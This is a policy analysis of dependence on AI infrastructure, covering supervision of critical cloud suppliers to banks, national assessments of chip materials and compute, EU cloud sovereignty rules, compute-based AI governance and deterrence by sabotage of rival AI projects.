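Supervisors can see a bank's contract with a supplier much more easily than the subcontractors and facilities that the supplier relies on. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that exposures through "clients of clients of clients" are probably not fully observed. The European registers include some subcontractors, but a bank can list only those its suppliers tell it about, and AI companies seldom disclose which buildings run a particular model.

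UK regulators get the information from the supplier instead. Their rules require a designated supplier to manage the risks in its own supply chain and to map what its critical services depend on. This should work better than asking hundreds of banks to trace the same chain, but the rules cover only nine companies so far. Neither CrowdStrike nor Cloudflare is among them, although both have caused outages at many organisations at once.

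### Whether designation helps the largest suppliers

Designating suppliers as critical might strengthen the companies whose size caused the concern. A bank's purchasing department could treat the designation as a sign of quality and choose a designated cloud over a smaller rival. The EU allows suppliers to apply for the status, which would make little sense unless some expected to benefit.

The costs of supervision can also weigh more heavily on small suppliers. Suppose complying costs every designated supplier £5 million a year. That is 0.25% of income for a cloud company that earns £2 billion from British finance, but 10% for a payments company that earns £50 million. On 24 November the UK regulators asked how they should recover their own costs and requested data on suppliers' income from the supervised services (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing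 cloud providers*, 2026). Fees proportional to that income would not widen the gap between large and small suppliers, but they would not reduce the cost of complying.

Regulators have not fully answered this objection, but they insist that designation is not authorisation. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that oversight covers only the resilience of services to financial firms. A bank that understood this would not treat designation as a recommendation, but there is no evidence yet on how banks treat it. In a few years, supervisors could check whether designated suppliers have gained customers faster than comparable rivals.

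### Exit plans that nobody has tried

A financial firm is supposed to know how it would leave an important supplier, but a written plan is weak evidence that it could. The European registers record whether a firm has an exit plan, which is much easier to establish than whether the plan works. A full test would mean moving live services to another supplier, which is very expensive and could cause an outage. Firms therefore have good reasons to test only parts of their plans, and supervisors publish little about how often firms run even these partial tests.

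An exit plan may also be too slow for the emergency. A plan for an orderly exit from a cloud provider over 18 months would help a bank if the provider raised its prices or was slowly going bankrupt, but not during a 14-hour outage or if a government withdrew a model with same-day notice. For those cases, the bank needs a substitute it can switch to within the time it can survive without the service.

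Shelby gives the example of a bank that replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model. If the bank then dismantles the old rules, it has no fallback, even if its records show one. A manual process is no fallback either if the staff who knew how to run it have left. Shelby proposes that staff practise with the AI switched off, often enough to keep the skill.

Supervisors reply that these plans are the firms' own responsibility, and that the new regimes add to the existing rules without replacing them. That is reasonable for a single bank, which knows its own systems best, but it does not address the ten banks that all plan to move to cloud B. To check whether those plans are compatible, supervisors would have to collect each bank's expected capacity needs, total them for each backup supplier, and ask the supplier how much it could provide on the same day.

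## How governments weigh AI dependence in national and military planning

Bank supervisors mainly consider what would happen if a cloud company failed. Governments also have to consider failures involving chips, power and models, and the possibility that another government might cause a failure deliberately. The United States, the EU, the UK, South Korea and China all addressed the problem in documents from 2025 and 2026, but they measured such different things that their findings don't show which of them is most exposed.

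### What each government assesses

South Korea first assessed its chip industry's supply of materials. In March 2026, within a week of the start of the Gulf war, its industry ministry said the industry depended heavily on the Middle East for 14 items besides helium, including bromine and chip inspection equipment, according to Evertiq's *South Korea flags risk to semiconductor materials amid Iran conflict* (2026). The Korea Economic Institute's *How South Korea Is Trying to Increase Its Supply-Chain Resilience* instead counts helium among the 14. The ministry added that companies could get many of the items domestically or from other countries.

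Israel supplies 97.5% of South Korea's bromine imports, according to TrendForce's *Beyond Helium, 8 Material Risks May Hit Korea's Chip Supply Chain* (2026). This share alone puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 0.95, close to a monopoly. But other countries produce bromine, and Israel's ports are outside the Gulf, so closing the Strait of Hormuz doesn't block its exports. A chip factory would still have to test a new supplier's product, because it needs very pure bromine compounds for etching. The import share indicates how much supply the factory could lose, but doesn't measure how many weeks it would need to replace it.

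A list of materials also leaves out energy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that South Korean industry runs on power generated largely from imported fossil fuels, and that the country buys about 70% of its crude oil from the Middle East. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lessons from the Middle East Conflict*, the government has since begun a broader "Basic Plan for Resource Security" that includes larger reserves.

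The United States screens materials by how much a supply disruption would harm its economy. For its 2025 list of critical minerals, the US Geological Survey modelled more than 1,200 trade disruptions involving 84 minerals and estimated the effects on 402 industries. This method measures harm better than import share, because losing a cheap material can stop production of an expensive product. But helium was not on the list, probably because the United States produces so much of it. A few months later, the Gulf helium shortage threatened the Asian factories that make American companies' AI chips. A country that assesses only its own imports can overlook materials that its foreign suppliers have to import.

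The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) aims to make allies depend on American technology and to keep adversaries' technology out of American AI infrastructure. It recommends selling allies complete packages of chips, models and software. It also recommends agreements with cloud companies that would give the Defense Department priority access to computing in a national emergency. Priority access would not add computing capacity, so civilian users would bear the shortage. The department has since excluded Anthropic because it also treats a supplier's limits on use as a risk.

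The UK government mostly assesses computing capacity. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025) distinguishes between computing that the state owns or allocates, private computing in Britain, and computing in partner countries that Britain can use by agreement. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (July 2025) promises to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030 and forecasts that Britain will need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres. These figures show how much computing Britain expects to need, but not how long it could manage if a foreign supplier withdrew. Finance is further ahead because financial firms have to test against severe but plausible disruptions.

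China's public plans set goals rather than scoring risks. In October 2025 the Communist Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" for decisive breakthroughs in chips, basic software and several other technologies. China's share of global chipmaking investment rose from 6.8% in 2012 to 42.3% in 2024, then fell to 36.5% in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which supports a proposed EU law on chips. China also exploits other countries' dependence. Since August 2023 its exporters have needed licences to sell gallium and germanium abroad, a requirement that raised prices by about 20%.

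| | What it assesses | Main indicators | Disruption considered | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Chip materials and equipment | Imports from the Middle East | The Gulf war | Other suppliers, larger reserves |
| United States | Minerals, foreign technology | Economic loss, country of origin | Over 1,200 trade disruptions | Domestic production, exports to allies, military priority |
| UK | Computing capacity, suppliers to finance | Capacity, importance to the financial system | Severe disruptions, in finance | Public computing, partners, supervision |
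| China | Core technologies | Progress towards self-reliance | None stated in the recommendations | Domestic substitutes |
| EU | Chip products, cloud providers | Import concentration, substitutes, foreign control | Conflict over Taiwan, foreign orders | Factories, shared data, rules for public buyers |

The OECD has calculated the share of each country's critical raw material imports that comes from countries restricting exports of those materials. For 2022 to 2024 it was 22.7% for the UK, 21.8% for South Korea and 18.4% for Japan, against a world average of 16.0%, according to Bloomingbit's *OECD Flags Severe Supply-Chain Risks for Samsung Electronics, LG Energy Solution*. The measure counts export taxes and licence requirements as well as bans, so much of this trade may continue normally.

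### How the European Commission scores chip dependence

The Commission's assessment is the easiest to follow step by step. Its main chart uses 2023 trade data to compare how concentrated the EU's imports of each product are with how far EU production could replace them. The two axes appear to come from a screening method that the Commission published in 2021, which has three tests:

1. Calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from foreign countries' shares of the imports from outside the EU. A result above 0.4 is a warning sign.
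2. Check whether more than half of all imports, including trade between EU countries, come from outside the EU.
3. Divide imports from outside the EU by the EU's own exports, which stand in for production. A result above 1 means that keeping every export at home would not replace the imports.

The European Commission puts China's share of germanium supply at about 79%, the United States' at 16% and the UK's at 3%. If imports had the same shares, the first test would give

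0.79² + 0.16² + 0.03² ≈ 0.65,

well above the limit. For the third test, suppose the EU imports €100 million of a product and exports €50 million. The ratio is 2, so exports could replace at most half of the imports. Gallium, germanium and some memory chips do badly on both axes of the chart.

The third test can make substitution look easier than it is. A trade category may combine ordinary industrial gas with the much purer gas that chip factories need, and a country can't replace imports of the purer gas with the ordinary gas it exports. Even when a replacement gas is pure enough, changing the supplier, the production site or the type of cylinder typically requires weeks to months of testing.

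The Commission discusses recovery times but does not score them. Replacing a gas supplier might take three months, while the EU's planned factory for advanced chips might begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033. Two products could therefore share a place on the chart even if supply of one would recover in months and the other in years.

The time to survive is missing because the European Commission doesn't know how much stock companies hold. It and the member states tried to find out through surveys, workshops and interviews, but companies did not have to answer, and the results were not detailed enough to identify the bottlenecks. In its *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) proposal, the Commission wants companies to share combined, non-sensitive data on a common platform. During an alert, the Commission could request more, though companies on the platform would not have to answer individual requests.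 Combined data may hide the most fragile users. If nine factories each hold 66 days' stock of a gas and one holds six days' stock, the average is still 60 days.

The European Commission cites, as its worst case, an estimate that a conflict around Taiwan could cost about 10% of world output. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show which European factories or data centres would stop first. The Commission ran a first simulation of chip shortages with member states in 2025 and intends to use it for a crisis plan due by mid-2027.

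The trade figures also record only where a chip came from last, which may be just where a factory packaged it. They exclude chips inside finished equipment, such as accelerators that arrive in servers, so they omit a large part of Europe's dependence on imported AI hardware.

A dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows why the packaging step matters. Nexperia makes wafers in Europe and packages many of the chips in China. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block company decisions that could harm Europe's supply. China soon responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, and the interruption cost an estimated €5 billion in lost output. The chips were ordinary, mostly for cars, and had been easy to overlook because they were cheap.

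### Cloud rules based on control

For cloud services, the European Commission looks mainly at who controls the provider. Three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market, according to its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which it published with its chips proposal. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

The proposal sets four assurance levels for clouds that public bodies use. In *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026), Filippo Gualtiero Blancato of Harvard's Belfer Center expects the big American clouds to meet the first level. They could reach the second through joint ventures with European majority owners. The third excludes foreign-controlled providers unless the Commission makes an exception for their home country, and the fourth requires full EU control. Only about 1% of public-sector data would need the fourth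 level.

Governments would have to assess their public services every two years, considering how sensitive the data are and what harm foreign access or an interruption could do. If an assessment required a different cloud, the public body would have at most 12 months to move. That deadline may be reasonable for a planned migration, but Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within a day of the American order.

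Some of the criteria address a sudden withdrawal. From level 2 upwards, a provider must list its software components, block remote features that could disrupt the service, and have a plan for replacing foreign software if its supplier fails or a government restricts it. But the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) place hardware "outside of the scope", so a provider could meet the highest level with servers that use American-designed chips from Taiwan.

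Some lawyers disagree with the emphasis on control. In *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, the law firm CMS calls such restrictions "blunt" and arguably ineffective. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* argues that a provider's rating would depend less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home country. A badly run European cloud could thus rank above a well-run American one, although both would have to meet cybersecurity standards. The Commission would reply that good engineering can't stop a foreign court or government from giving orders to a parent company. Both points seem right, so a public body also needs evidence of reliability.

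To track reliance on foreign clouds, the European Commission plans to measure European providers' share of revenue and of data-centre capacity, the number of public authorities they serve, and idle capacity. Idle capacity could help in an emergency, but none of these figures shows whether a hospital can switch clouds.

### The state as a tenant

Meheer Commuri, a Cambridge student, proposes a score for this kind of dependence in a prize essay. Commuri (2026), in *The State as Tenant*, argues that a government that runs tax collection or health records on a rented cloud is a tenant of its own administration. It keeps the legal authority to pay a pension but can't do so if the landlord's machines stop. The score is

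*D* × *C* × *L*,

where *D* is the share of essential government functions on commercial clouds, *C* is the largest provider's share of the government's cloud use, and *L* is lock-in, the difficulty of moving elsewhere. Each runs from 0 to 1.

| | *D* | *C* | *L* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| France | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
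| United Kingdom | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Thailand | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Denmark | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

Denmark does worst because it has moved so much of its government online with American providers. Commuri makes a good point that a digitally advanced state can also be fragile, which rankings of digital government tend to miss.

The numbers are only illustrative, as Commuri says, and multiplying them magnifies any error. If each of Denmark's inputs could be off by 0.1 either way, its score could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.57, which spans three of the essay's four risk categories. The essay also gives the wrong date for Amazon's October 2025 outage, so its factual details need checking.

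Commuri claims that a state with a very high score must improve at least two inputs at once, but under the formula, improving one can be enough. If all three inputs are 0.85, the score is 0.61. Reducing only lock-in to 0.3 lowers the score to 0.22, which moves the state from the worst category to the second best. A tested way out of lock-in is therefore more valuable than the essay suggests.

The score does not include how long a government could operate without its cloud or how long a replacement would take. It also assigns no risk to a state-owned data centre, even if its chips, software and models all come from abroad.

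### Domestic capacity, allies, reserves or acceptance

Supporters of domestic capacity want a supply that no foreign government can interrupt. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argues in *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) that Europe can't rely on foreign suppliers to keep its hospitals and power grids working. The sums the package aims to attract include €120 billion for chips and €200 billion for data centres, but Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that these are mostly targets for investment by others.

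Cost is the main obstacle. Building a chip factory in South Korea costs about half as much as in the EU, and European electricity has recently cost about twice as much as American or Chinese electricity. An advanced factory also needs customers, and Europe designs only about 2% of the world's new advanced chips. Blancato warns that faster data-centre permits could mainly help the American companies already building in Europe.

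Others prefer specialisation among allies, arguing that a country doesn't need to make everything if it makes something its partners can't do without, because cutting that country off would then hurt them too. EU companies hold about 92% of the market for lithography machines. South Korea leads in memory but is weaker in AI chips and advanced packaging, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Semiconductor*. Each would find it very expensive to copy the other's strengths.

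The strategy relies on allies continuing to treat each other as allies. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on AI chip exports that favoured some EU members over others, then withdrew the limits four months later. Europe also has less independent control over lithography than its market share suggests, since the Commission says that using this control depends on coordination with Washington.

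A country can keep reserves and fallback plans without building its own industry. Stockpiles gave chipmakers time during the helium shortage, but stockpiling would work less well for accelerators. For the cloud, Commuri recommends "bounded sovereignty", in which a government keeps its own capacity for its most important functions and practises moving the rest. The EU's chip proposal would also allow common purchasing and priority orders in a crisis, according to the legislative tracker BILL. Priority orders only determine who receives the available chips, so they would not help if production stopped and no chips were left to allocate.

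The last option is to accept dependence in return for better service. Suppose a foreign cloud is down 0.2% of the time and a national one 1%, a difference of about 70 hours a year. Suppose also that an order from the foreign government would stop the foreign cloud for 30 days, or 720 hours. If the chance of such an order is below about 10% a year, the foreign cloud still has less downtime on average.

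Average downtime is a better measure for a museum's website than for an ambulance service, for which a month without computers could be far worse than 720 hours of outages spread over time. The case for accepting dependence is therefore strongest for services that can tolerate long outages. The EU proposal partly reflects this, since it lets authorities depart from the assurance levels when a suitable service is unavailable or would be disproportionately expensive. Switching cloud providers is also expensive. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* records that the board, which checks the Commission's work, gave a negative second opinion before letting the proposal proceed. The board still wanted migration costs included in the summary of costs and benefits.

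### Concentration as a means of control

Concentration may also make AI easier for governments to oversee, an advantage missing from all of these strategies. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and their co-authors argue that governments can oversee AI more easily through computing than through data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips, and sellers can withhold them, which is impossible with a published idea. Very few companies design and make the most advanced chips, so a government can also reach most of the supply through those companies.

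Sastry and co-authors describe three ways governments could use the concentrated supply of AI chips. They could see who is building powerful AI, for example through a register of advanced chips. They could also direct computing towards beneficial work and enforce rules, perhaps by requiring several parties to approve a very large training run. Each of these would be much harder if a hundred companies in fifty countries made equally good AI chips. A country that reduces this concentration to make its supply safer may therefore also make dangerous AI projects harder to find.

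Sastry and co-authors acknowledge that the same powers could invade privacy, damage the economy and concentrate political power, so they recommend narrow rules that exempt ordinary computing. The American orders of 2026 give critics a stronger example of how a government that controls the supply can set conditions over which foreign users have little say. The strikes in the Gulf showed that attackers can also exploit the visibility of large data centres.

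Controls built into AI chips would make the dilemma harder. A chip that reports its location, or won't run without permission, could help detect smuggling and enforce an international agreement, but it could also let its maker's government turn off a foreign hospital's AI system. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied there were any. Suspicions like these encourage countries to develop their own chips, which would weaken the controls over time.

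Controlling computing power also limits the training of new models more effectively than the use of published ones. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability, so a fixed limit on training gradually becomes less useful. Chip concentration is therefore a temporary advantage for oversight, though it could still be valuable while the most advanced models need huge data centres.

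### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state with AI far beyond human ability could dominate its rivals. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to building such AI, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its power supply or data centres. Since every leading state is vulnerable to this, in their view none should expect to win a race for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

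They recommend that states make their threats clear, keep the largest data centres away from cities and develop ways to inspect one another's projects. They hope the threat of sabotage will make sabotage unnecessary and give states a reason to negotiate.

The argument needs several assumptions. Rivals must be able to see a dangerous project in time, recognise it as dangerous and disable it without starting a larger war. The state behind the project must also believe that they would act. A simple model shows how reliable the sabotage has to be. Let success be worth *V*, let a sabotaged project cost *K*, and let *p* be the chance that the project survives. Racing pays on average if

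*p* > *K* / (*V* + *K*).

If a state would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from failure, sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time to deter it from racing. A serious risk of war would increase the loss from failure and make deterrence easier, but it would also make rivals more reluctant to carry out the sabotage.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that the nuclear analogy is weak. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas this strategy requires a rival to strike before it is sure of the danger. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that rivals who mainly watch chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms. A state might then act too late, or attack a harmless project.

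Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Compute Concentration and Systemic Risk in the Digital Economy*, warns that governments could mistake a technical fault or sudden outage for hostile interference. The companies whose chatbots went down in September 2026 gave only a sentence or two of explanation. If a military AI project had a similar outage during a crisis, officials might have to decide whether to retaliate before engineers had found the cause.

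Dispersing data centres could strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on how the project uses them. Suppose a rival has an independent 80% chance of disabling each site. The table gives the chance that the project survives.

| Sites | If any one site can finish the work | If the work needs every site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

Spare sites with copies of the model make sabotage much less effective. A single training run spread over five sites is far more vulnerable, unless it can continue more slowly after losing one. In both cases, dispersal protects a project less against cyberattacks than against missiles, because sites with the same control software may share a flaw that lets an attacker disable them all.

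The Gulf strikes confirm that cheap weapons can disable large data centres, but they are weak evidence that this vulnerability deters an AI race. Iran said it was attacking support for the US military, and there is no sign that it was trying to stop a project for AI dominance. The UAE responded by considering dispersed and underground sites, which suggests that states will try to escape their vulnerability instead of accepting it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are probably right that rivals would be tempted to sabotage a project they feared, but it is much less clear that this temptation would keep the peace.

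### National capacity built on imported technology

Most countries that want AI sovereignty will use chips, software and models from abroad. Running these on a national cloud rather than a foreign company's can still protect a country against some failures.

| What goes wrong | Foreign cloud | National cloud with imported technology |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government orders the cloud company to stop | Service may stop at once | Service continues |
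| A foreign government stops chip exports | Existing service continues | Existing service continues, but growth stops |
| A company withdraws its model | The model stops | A stored copy continues, if the licence and software allow it |
| Both clouds use the same faulty software | Both may fail | Both may fail |
| War destroys domestic data centres | Copies abroad may survive | Everything may be lost without copies abroad |

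The largest benefit of owning the machines and keeping a model on them is time. A government that does so could run for years without new chips while it negotiates or finds other suppliers, whereas one that rents everything may lose access as soon as a foreign order cuts it off. The EU's sovereignty levels leave out hardware, which is reasonable if the goal is to keep essential services running next month. It would be a mistake if chips began to need a foreign company's permission to run.

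National ownership does much less to prevent technical faults. A new national cloud may use the same operating system, security software and chip drivers as the clouds it replaces, and its staff may have less experience. It could have more ordinary outages and still be exposed to a faulty update like CrowdStrike's in 2024. National ownership reduces common-cause failures only if the provider also replaces the components that fail together.

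A supplier's nationality can mislead buyers about which country's export controls apply to its products. Three companies sell about 80% of chip-design software, and one of them, Siemens EDA, has a European parent. But much of its technology came from an American company that Siemens bought, so if a European chip designer switched to Siemens to avoid American export controls, those controls may still apply.

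National capacity built on imports lowers the risk of a sudden political cut-off, but it does little about shared faults and can increase the damage from a war at home. This is a reason to build a modest amount of capacity rather than a complete domestic copy of the AI stack. A government could run its most urgent services on its own machines, store models it has already tested, keep encrypted copies abroad, and buy ordinary computing from whoever provides it best. It would also need to disconnect the foreign services occasionally, under controlled conditions, to see which of its own systems stop working.
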